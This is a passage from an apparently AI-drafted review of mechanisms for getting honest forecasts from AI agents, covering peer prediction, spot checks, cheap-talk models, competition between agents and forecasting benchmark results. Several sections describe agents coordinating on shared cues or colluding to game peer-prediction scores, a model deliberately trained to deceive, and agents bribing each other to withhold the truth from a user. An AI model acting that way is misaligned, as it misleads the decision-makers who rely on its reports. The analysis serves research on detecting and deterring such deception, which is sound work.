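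The protection disappears when agents have the same stake. Suppose two agents both want a high probability on the same 10% of questions. If only one of them always says "yes" on those questions and is honest on the rest, its payment falls from 0.18 to 0.162. If both do this, they always agree on those questions, so their overall agreement rises to 0.712. Agreement across questions rises only to 0.505, and each agent earns the difference, 0.207. Neither would then gain by being the only one to return to honesty. The payment therefore encourages selective lying, which is already the hardest kind to find in a track record.

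### Spot checks

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose comparing some reports with a trusted evaluation, such as a teaching assistant's grade, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. The evaluation can be noisy as long as it is unbiased. This makes spot checks possible on some questions with no recorded outcome, if a careful human assessment can substitute for one.

Agents can be paid for unchecked reports with either a fixed amount or an amount set by peer prediction. Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the peer-prediction rules they examined, using peer prediction instead of a fixed amount never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium, and can increase it.

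Suppose answering honestly takes effort equivalent to 0.03 units of payment, and following the cue takes none. The checks use the same payment formula, with an evaluator that is always correct as the agent's partner. On a checked question, an honest agent expects a payment of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and an agent that follows the cue expects zero.

| | Honest agents | Agents that follow the cue | Checks needed |
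|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay on unchecked questions | 0.30c − 0.03 | 0 | 10% |
| Peer prediction on unchecked questions | 0.30c + 0.18(1 − c) − 0.03 | 0.50(1 − c) | 56% |

Here c is the share of questions checked, and the table omits the fixed reward because both kinds of agent receive it. With a fixed reward, checking just over 10% of questions makes honesty the best choice whatever the other agents do. With peer prediction, the checks must also outweigh the 0.50 that agents receive by following the cue together. If all its peers follow the cue, an agent still does better by following it too when 56% of questions are checked, and honesty becomes the better choice only at about 66%.

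If the trusted evaluator is right only 80% of the time, the honest agent's expected payment for a checked question falls to 0.18, and the share of questions that must be checked with fixed pay rises from 10% to 17%. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of this type worked well over three years in a large university class.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved a more optimistic result, that honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trustworthy agent is also answering each question. Their proof assumes that the agents have nothing else to coordinate on. A small chance of a trustworthy agent is enough to break up a group that always says "yes", because that group earns nothing, but it is not enough to break up a group that earns 0.50 by following a cue.

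Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a scoring method by the share of tasks an evaluator would have to spot-check to motivate effort equally well. They cite earlier simulations in which some peer-prediction scores responded to changes in effort about as well as spot checks on 20% of tasks did. But they assume that agents truthfully report what they observe, and study only how hard agents work. Their results support using peer prediction for careless agents, but do not refute Gao and colleagues' objection for strategic ones.

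### Removing a known cue

A decision-maker who knows the cue can stop rewarding agents for using it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies human workers who copy their answers from a language model. The employer asks a language model the same questions, then compares workers' answers across different questions only when the model gave those questions the same answer.

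In the yes-or-no example, agents that follow the cue now always agree, both on shared questions and across the comparison questions, so they earn zero. Honest agents still earn 0.18 because the cue is unrelated to the truth.

The researchers replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, including some that copied GPT-4. They measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, that chance was 85% with the adjustment and 70% without it. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the adjustment added only one or two percentage points.

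The adjustment works less well if the employer's model differs from the one the workers copied. Two sets of answers from the same model also share some errors that cannot be detected from a third set. Workers can exploit the remaining shared errors by combining the model's answer with their own judgment, for example by saying "yes" if either points to "yes". For AI agents, deciding what to remove is a harder problem. An employer who wants human opinions can treat a language model's answer as a low-effort cue to be removed, but when the forecasters are themselves language models, that answer is the information a decision-maker wants.

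### The truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Other methods ask each agent for its own answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. Dražen Prelec introduced this approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits his method as the first peer-prediction method that does not require the designer to know how agents' observations are related.

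The truth serum pays for accurate predictions of the others' answers. It also pays for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that receives more votes than the agents predicted, even if most agents voted against it.

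Suppose a claim sounds plausible but is false, and 70% of claims like it are true. Evidence for such a claim is found by 90% of agents when it is true and by 60% when it is false. All the agents know these figures.

| Agent's evidence | Share of agents | Belief that the claim is true | Predicted share of "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the claim | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| Against the claim | 40% | 37% | 71% |

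The majority votes "yes", and the average belief in "yes" is 61%, so voting and averaging both give the wrong answer. But the agents predicted on average that 78% would vote "yes", and only 60% did. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly selects it.

The rule works here because each agent's prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 60%, so the actual share is below every prediction if the claim is false (60%) and above every prediction if it is true (90%). The truth serum's scoring formula also favours honesty. An agent with evidence against the claim expects a score of 0.20 if it votes "no" and −0.13 if it votes "yes".

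All of this assumes that the agents all know how often people would vote "yes" if the claim were true and if it were false. If they underestimated how convincing the false claim is and predicted 55% "yes" votes, the rule would select "yes". The truth serum's guarantee also requires a very large number of agents. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version works for small groups, but that agents can earn its maximum payment by all giving the same answer.

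An agent can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule through either its vote or its prediction. Suppose that liars who want the answer "yes" vote "yes" and predict that nobody else will. If they make up 16% of the agents in the example, the share of "yes" votes and the average prediction of that share are both about 66%. A slightly larger group reverses the result. The truth serum would penalize such inaccurate predictions heavily, but the surprisingly popular rule alone does not.

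There is little evidence on how the rule works with language models. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of combining marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 student assignments, including a variant of the rule. Combining the models did not reliably improve on the best single one, because all three marked weak work too high and strong work too low. The variant was not a real test of the rule, because it picked the mark to which the models gave the highest average probability, and the models did not predict each other's marks.

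### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the predictor, then estimates how likely it is that one of them, the target, would write the answer it wrote. The predictor does this once without any other answer to the question and once after reading the answer of another model, the source. The source's score is

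log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

where Aₛ is the source's answer and Aₜ is the target's. The score is positive if reading the source's answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. Every model takes a turn as source and as target. To help the predictor learn how the models write, the prompt also includes their answers to three earlier questions.

In the yes-or-no example with two honest agents, the source scores ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 when they agree and ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 when they disagree, for an average of 0.066. This average is the mutual information between the answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other.

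Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first assumes that all the models and the predictor have the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer cannot increase its mutual information with another answer.

This theorem considers only agents that base their reports on their own honest answers, so it does not rule out agents using a shared cue. Agents that follow the 50/50 cue would earn ln(1/0.50) = 0.69, about ten times the honest score, if the predictor learned this pattern. Honesty can also tie with other behaviour, such as both agents reversing every answer, which leaves the mutual information unchanged.

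The second theorem allows prior beliefs to differ, provided that the participants and predictors come from the same population. If there are enough of both, honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The number needed of each is at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

where I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far prior beliefs can differ, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

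With I₀ and L₀ at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a question with four possible answers requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors. If the answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the experiments, most of which used a handful of participants and one predictor, are far outside the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't support their results.

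### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so the models had to answer in their own words, and used the correct answers only to measure results.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to be deceptive, using 50,000 false answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The scores came from groups of four copies of the original model, with one copy in each group instructed to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters and had no training for the task.

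This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than having a judge model read each answer and rate its quality directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, over fifty times as many as the predictor.

The experiment shows that a very weak model can provide a useful training signal without having the answers. But three of the four copies were honest, so an answer that helped predict the others was usually honest. The deceptive copy was also instructed to write convincing falsehoods rather than to obtain a high score.

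### Weak predictors and strong judges

In further tests, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the predictor's size, and generally worked better as the size gap grew.

The paper explains this by analogy with a juror who must predict a defendant's answer after hearing an informant. A juror who cannot solve the problem alone depends on the informant much more than one who can, so an honest informant helps that juror more and a dishonest one does more harm.

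The pattern is less regular than this explanation suggests. In a comparison of individual predictor-participant pairs, a predictor with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. But a 7-billion-parameter predictor did slightly better, at 81%, with participants less than a quarter of its size. A 3-billion-parameter predictor got 44% with 7-billion-parameter participants, which is worse than guessing. A decision-maker would have to test each predictor on questions with known answers before relying on it.

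Peer prediction was also better at detecting deception than at identifying correct answers. The correlation between its scores and correctness was highest with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, at 0.19, and fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The correlation for a 7-billion-parameter judge was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong label, but this does not explain a negative correlation.

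The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In mathematics, models that reason correctly have a lot in common. Forecasts about politics or business may be more like the subjects where the method failed, but the experiments included no forecasts.

### When honest agents are not the majority

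These results might arise simply because the score measures how closely an answer resembles the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so the honest models were not a majority and did not share a style. Small predictors still distinguished the two groups better than larger ones did. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead human raters during ordinary training on their feedback, without any instruction to deceive. These tests partly answer the objection that the main experiments relied on an honest majority and scripted lies.

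The appendix on collusion reports results with four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor. A single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, they scored higher.

With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest participants still outscored deceptive ones when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared the scores a participant would get for an honest and a deceptive answer, holding the other participants' answers fixed. The honest answer scored higher overall, even when most of the others were deceptive. An agent trained on this score would therefore still have some incentive to be honest, although a decision-maker who ranked participants by score could pick deceptive ones.

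These participants all had the same instruction to deceive, but each wrote its false answer independently, so they were not really colluding. Agents that coordinated on one false answer would make each other much easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion and call for more research on it. The participants were also models from 2024 or earlier, and none had practised against the score. A stronger model with time to learn might find shared cues that these did not.

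### A ranking is not a probability

Even when the score works perfectly, it is not a calibrated probability. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a relative measure, suitable for deciding which of two models gave the better answer. Its size depends on the predictor and the other participants, so a score of 0.3 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

The score also cannot correct the simplest strategic bias. The agent that adds 1 to its log-odds reports 40% when it believes 20%, and 80% when it believes 60%. A predictor that has learned how this agent uses its numbers gets the same information from the inflated reports as from honest ones, so both earn the same score. The agent that always reports 60% earns zero, because its reports predict nothing. Peer prediction can therefore distinguish shifted reports from uninformative ones, which a raw Brier score does badly. But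 a decision-maker who wants to turn "80%" back into 60% still needs some questions with known answers.

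## Competition between agents with opposed interests

Accuracy payments and peer scores fail if an agent's outside stake exceeds what the decision-maker can pay, or if the agent has no use for the payment. A decision-maker who must rely on such agents can still choose which ones to question, and two agents that want opposite things may reveal more together than either would alone.

### One adviser whose claims nobody can check

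In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who has information the decision-maker needs but who wants a different decision. In their standard example, the adviser knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the adviser wants the action to be higher by a bias b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. The number could be the chance of an event, and the action the probability that the decision-maker assigns to it.

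Exact reports are not credible in Crawford and Sobel's model. If the decision-maker believed them, the adviser would add b. If the decision-maker subtracted b, the adviser would add 2b, and so on. In the earlier model of a manager who biases an earnings report, this escalation stopped because biasing the report lowered the manager's payoff. Misreporting does not directly lower the adviser's payoff in Crawford and Sobel's model, so the adviser can credibly reveal only which of several intervals contains the number.

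With a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, which meet at 0.133 and 0.467. The decision-maker responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval: 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. An adviser who sees exactly 0.133 would like an action of 0.183. That is equally far from the first two midpoints, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either message. Each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it, so fewer fit when the bias is larger. The number of intervals N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the decision-maker's mean squared error is

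1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

| Bias | Intervals | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

If the number is a probability, the last column is also the amount that the adviser's vagueness adds to the expected Brier score. These are the best cases, and there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing useful and the decision-maker ignores the adviser.

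The adviser also suffers from the imprecision, and it never gets the upward shift it wants because the decision-maker's action is correct on average. Both would be better off if the adviser could commit to telling the truth.

### A second adviser

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, let the decision-maker consult two experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. Roughly, an expert who also wants a higher number has little reason to correct the first expert's exaggeration. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed, but it doesn't reveal everything, because the second expert wants to object even to an honest report. They found that a longer debate, with a chance to rebut, can lead to full revelation.

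Two advisers who report at the same time can also reveal everything in theory, if the decision-maker threatens to respond to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. Suppose one wants the action to be 0.1 too high and the other wants it 0.1 too low. If they report 0.6 and 0.5, the decision-maker chooses 0, which is worse for the adviser who lied than the result of an honest report. But the threat is useless if the advisers observe the true value with even slight errors, because honest reports will then often differ. Two honest forecasting agents, for example, would rarely give exactly the same probability.

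Full revelation is easier when the decision has several dimensions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two or more advisers can then usually reveal everything in equilibrium, however large their conflict of interest. The decision-maker asks each adviser only about the aspect on which that adviser has no reason to lie.

Suppose a city should spend $60 million on roads and $30 million on rail. A contractor that builds both wants each figure to be $20 million higher, and a road lobby wants to move $20 million from rail to roads. The city can ask the lobby for the total and the contractor for the difference between the two figures. The lobby gains nothing from misreporting the total, so it reports $90 million. The contractor gains nothing from misreporting the difference, so it reports $30 million. The city can then work out both figures, and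 could still do so if the biases were ten times as large.

The method requires the city to know the direction of each bias. If the contractor really wanted $20 million more for roads but only $10 million more for rail, it would overstate the difference by $10 million, and the city would spend $65 million on roads and $25 million on rail. The method also fails if the biases are parallel. Two contractors that want both figures raised equally will tell the truth about the difference, but not about the total. Parallel biases are rare in the mathematical model, but they may be common among AI models with similar training.

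Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version of this idea on people, using two yes-or-no facts. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one. The size of the gain depended partly on whether sender and receiver agreed about one of the dimensions and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

More advisers can also leave a decision-maker worse off. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, the decision-maker consults experts one at a time and can't tell which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the decision-maker from asking anyone else. The decision-maker may then lose when more experts are available or when consultation is cheaper, and cheap consultation is one of the main attractions of AI agents.

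### Evidence that agents can withhold but not fake

All these models assume that nobody can check what an adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with models of verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can withhold information but cannot lie. The disclosure models apply to an agent that quotes a document or supplies a program, provided the decision-maker opens the document or runs the program. The agent's overall probability estimate usually can't be checked this way.

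A single biased agent may be enough to learn the truth if it can prove what it knows. Suppose an agent wants the decision-maker to believe that a number between 0 and 1 is high, and it can either prove the number or stay silent. If the decision-maker took silence to mean 0.5, the agent would reveal everything above 0.5. Silence would then suggest an average of 0.25, so the agent would also reveal everything above 0.25. This repeats until the decision-maker takes silence to mean 0, and the agent reveals any number above that.

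A decision-maker can work out what an agent has withheld only if it knows how much evidence the agent has. Suppose an agent shows three favourable test results. A decision-maker who knows that the agent ran five tests can infer that the other two were unfavourable, while one who thinks it ran only three will be misled. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves more generally that a decision-maker who expects the agent to have more evidence responds less favourably to every message.

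Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough if the decision-maker is neither. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise that competition works in that model when, whatever the truth is, some adviser wants it known. In the example, an opposed agent with access to the same records would produce the two missing results, but adding more agents that wanted a favourable verdict would not, however many there were.

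### Goals that surround the user's

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to any number of AI agents with arbitrary goals. A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. She has some relevant information, and the agents all have the same additional information. Each agent's payoff depends on her action and on the facts. Developers first fix a conversation rule for each agent, which determines how it will continue any conversation, much as they fix a model's weights before release. The user learns the rules, talks to the agents and then acts.

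The central condition is that some weighted mixture of the agents' goals comes close to the user's goal. For k agents with payoffs U₁ to U_k, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state of the world

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − the user's payoff| ≤ ε

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and ε measures how far the user's goal is from the best mixture of the agents' goals. The convex hull of the agents' goals is the set of all such mixtures. Collina and colleagues call the condition market alignment because it applies to the agents as a group, and no individual agent has to satisfy it.

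The main example is a doctor who consults agents sponsored by drug companies. Each agent shares the doctor's goal of good patient outcomes but also gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own agent, and every bonus is 0.2. An equal mixture of the agents' goals is then the doctor's goal plus 0.067, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The constant removes the 0.067, so ε is zero. If the third company had no agent, its drug would get no bonus, and the smallest possible ε would be 0.05.

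The agents must also care about the patients. If each wanted only its own bonus, an equal mixture of their payoffs would be the same for every drug and would not identify the best one. The theorems would then guarantee nothing useful, although Collina and colleagues cite other work in which zero-sum competition reveals everything under a technical condition.

Suppose a city official judges designs for a new road by speed and safety, and gives each a weight of 50%. One agent gives speed a weight of 90% and another gives it 30%. A mixture of one-third of the first agent's goal and two-thirds of the second's gives speed exactly 50%, so the official's goal is inside the hull. If the agents instead gave speed weights of 60%, 75% and 90%, every mixture would give speed at least 60%. The official's goal would then be outside the hull, and adding a thousand more agents with weights between 60% and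 90% would not change that. In that case, ε is 0.1 if some designs are perfect on one criterion and worthless on the other.

### Three guarantees

The first theorem applies when a single agent that fully shared the user's goal could lead her to the best action given everyone's information. Then, in every equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get with that agent.

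The proof uses the fact that any agent could switch to the ideal agent's rule, and the user would then take the best action whichever agent had switched. In equilibrium, no agent prefers this ideal outcome to the current one. The ideal outcome therefore scores no higher than the current one under any weighted mixture of the agents' goals, and one such mixture is within ε of the user's own goal. So the user can prefer the ideal outcome by at most 2ε, because using the mixture in place of the user's goal misvalues each of the two outcomes by up to ε.

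This works only if the agents respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is, and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is, and 0 for any conviction. The judge's payoff is always the sum of the other two.

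If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty. When the defence says "innocent", the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting and, by assumption, acquits. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. But a prosecutor who knew the defence's strategy would reveal the truth, which would raise the prosecutor's expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. Pooling reports from agents that were each trained without regard to the others may therefore give the user less than the theorem guarantees.

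A second theorem holds even if the ideal agent gives the user only approximate estimates of how good each action is. It requires the user to report her current estimates honestly in every round and then choose an action at random, favouring those that look better. It also assumes that each side's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The earlier example of two coins, where the event is that they differ, violates this assumption because neither coin is informative without the other.

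The resulting bound is very loose. It subtracts several errors from the best possible payoff, and one of them depends on the length of the conversation. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds to reduce that error to 0.1. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem does not show that they do.

In the third theorem, the user evaluates every agent and then relies only on the one that serves her best. The 2ε guarantee then holds without assuming anything about how informative the ideal agent would be. If the user were doing worse than the guarantee, any agent could win her over by adopting the ideal agent's rule, and at least one would prefer the result. This is probably the most practical version, since companies already test several models before choosing one. But the user must know how well she would do with each agent,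 which normally requires cases where the outcome has been checked.

### Experiments on the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted mixtures of models come closer to a user's goal than any single model does. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge like an ordinary person, scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, and these scores stood in for the user's goal. The 100 agents were the same model with reworded versions of the prompt. In another, the goal was the average human rating of each film in a database, and the agents again came from 100 reworded prompts. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

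With weights that added up to 1, the best mixture had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single agent's on ethics and 71% lower on films. When the weights could have any total, the reductions were 52% and 75%, and the mixtures used only about 18 of the 100 agents on ethics and 26 on films. A plain average did poorly and was worse than the best single agent on films. Agents with distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

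A third test used survey answers from real people on topics such as race and climate. Nine language models served as the agents, and each person's answers served as a user's goal. The best mixture of models with non-negative weights consistently matched people better than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't establish it. The theorems assume the error is small for every action in every situation, while the experiments measured the average error. The first two tests also varied only the prompt given to one model, so they provide little evidence about a bias that the model has under every prompt.

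Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small tables of payoffs with up to six agents. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and in some cases no better. In most cases, the user did significantly better with two agents than with one. The agents in these simulations were optimization algorithms, so it remains open whether language models would compete the same way.

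### Payoffs, averages and collusion

The user can get the best possible payoff even when the average report is poorly calibrated. Suppose two agents reveal all they know and three others always report 99%. This is an equilibrium, because no agent acting alone can change what the user learns. The user ignores the three uninformative agents and gets the best possible payoff, but when the true chance is 20%, the average report is 67%. A user who acts only when the probability is above 50% could also get the best payoff from agents that reveal only whether it is above 50%.

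The agents in the model all have the same information, so the theorems are about getting them to reveal it. The theorems don't show that competition would combine information when each agent holds a different part of it, which is a major reason to pool forecasts.

The definition of equilibrium also leaves out collusion, because it considers only agents that change their rules one at a time. In the courtroom example, the truth lowers the defence's payoff by 1/3 and raises the prosecutor's by 2/3, so the defence couldn't afford to bribe the prosecutor to stay silent. If the defence's payoffs were three times as large, the judge's goal would still be a weighted combination of the two lawyers' goals. But the truth would lower the defence's payoff by 1, so the defence could pay the prosecutor 0.8 to stay silent, which would leave both lawyers better off and the judge worse off. An operator that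 controls several agents can make them collude without a bribe. If the operator gives speed a weight of 90%, all its agents count as a single point at 90%, whatever goals they claim to have.

Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect the condition to hold in a large market. If every developer aims at the user's goal and misses it at random, the misses average out. With 10 possible actions and 10 states of the world, 415 models are enough, by their formula, for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. The user could still lose up to 0.2, a fifth of the payoff scale. The argument requires the misses to be independent and to have no common direction, but the models shared most of the habitual skew that *OptimismBench* measured.

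Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylized. It assumes that the agents find the equilibrium of a very complex game, that the user interprets everything she hears correctly, and that developers fix an agent's behaviour in advance. They also note that models without such commitment, like Crawford and Sobel's, may become more relevant as agents change over time. Competition might reveal much less if developers can't commit in this way.

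In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues consider many users with different goals, and agents with different information. If developers can give each user a different conversation rule, a version of the condition guarantees every user nearly the payoff they would get from an ideal agent that has only the information all the agents share. If every user gets the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download, the same condition allows equilibria in which the agents reveal almost nothing. An agent may withhold information from everyone because some users would act on it in ways that conflict with the agent's goals. A stronger condition, under which the agents' goals are mixtures of the users' goals, restores the guarantee with some further assumptions. In tests on the survey data, the errors for this stronger condition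 were about 40% larger.

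## Measured results from pooled language models

Language models already forecast real events in benchmarks and tournaments, usually with no incentive other than a good score. The results show how much pooling helps when the agents are trying to be accurate, so they give a rough upper limit on what a decision-maker can expect when some agents misreport.

### Averaging, supervision and rescaling

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. A forecasting agent researches each question in ten separate runs, choosing its own news searches and giving a probability in each. A supervisor agent then looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches for evidence that would settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. Finally, the system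 applies Platt scaling, which here multiplies the log-odds by √3, turning 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets and public datasets.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average without the highest and lowest run | 0.1142 |
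| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor also runs its own searches | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

For squared error, the gain from averaging equals the variance of the individual forecasts around their average. The gain of 0.0042 therefore means that a run typically differed from the average by six or seven percentage points. Averaging ten runs removes most of this noise, and adding a thousand more would lower the score by only about 0.0005. Scores on another set of questions also fell steeply up to five runs and only slightly from five to 15.

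In these results, the median did as well as the average, although in theory it is noisier when every agent is honest. It can therefore serve as a precaution against a dishonest minority with little loss of performance.

Two of the three supervisors did worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues found from these supervisors' written reasoning that they gave too much weight to outliers. A strategic agent could exploit this by submitting an unusual forecast with a persuasive explanation. The third supervisor, which checked disputed facts itself, did better, but it also had evidence that the ten runs lacked.

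Platt scaling produced the largest gain. It changes the probabilities without merging any, so resolution stays the same and the whole reduction of 0.0064 comes from lower miscalibration. That figure is uncertain because the complete system, including the supervisor, has the same score of 0.1076. Either the supervisor adds nothing once the forecasts have been rescaled, or the last row of the table includes its contribution and Platt scaling accounts for only 0.0049.

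Alur and colleagues think that training on human feedback makes models hedge, so that they forecast 60% when they should forecast 85%. This may explain some of the underconfidence, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The best multiplier for the median forecast of human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records who had no such training, was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Pooling itself makes forecasts underconfident when the forecasters have different information. The best multiplier for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, and hedging by the models may account for the difference.

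Corrections fitted to one set of questions lost much of their benefit when applied to another. Isotonic regression scored 0.1097 when the researchers fitted it to the other questions in the same benchmark, but 0.1134 when they fitted it to an older benchmark, hardly better than no correction. Platt scaling lost about half its gain, going from 0.1071 to 0.1104. The fixed multiplier of √3, from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden, beat both transferred corrections. These forecasters had no incentive to change their behaviour between the two benchmarks. A correction for strategic agents would face the same problem with new questions, and the agents might also adapt to it.

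### Comparisons with human forecasters

On the same 498 questions, the median superforecast scored 0.1110 and the median forecast from the general public scored 0.1451. The AI system's lead over the superforecasters is too small to be statistically significant. Because the questions had already resolved, its searches could have returned the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks, and found that removing every response a detector flagged raised the error by only 0.17%.

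The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extended this conclusion to the leading systems of July 2026. The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it estimated statistically how well the same people would have done on later questions. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

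Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the importance of the finding. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work. It argues that anyone could answer some of the benchmark's market questions with a sports database or climate records, and that these questions are unlike the novel geopolitical ones its clients ask. It also cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices.

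Models that copy the market price are a problem for anyone who pools forecasts. If ten models repeat the price, the pool counts one source ten times, and a trader who manipulates the market moves all ten forecasts. Alur and colleagues note that the best earlier model on ForecastBench had the market price in its prompt but scored 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price. Their own system scored 0.085 on these questions without seeing the price and 0.075 with it, so it had information of its own, though there were only 76 such questions.

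A harder test used 322 questions from heavily traded markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market price scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126, where lower is better. A mixture with two-thirds of its weight on the price and one-third on the system scored 0.106. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore still improve on the market price when the two are combined.

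The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, which each season compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros. The table gives the bot team's score relative to the Pros, with zero meaning a tie. The intervals come from Metaculus, and the summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score (points per question) | 95% confidence interval |
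|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

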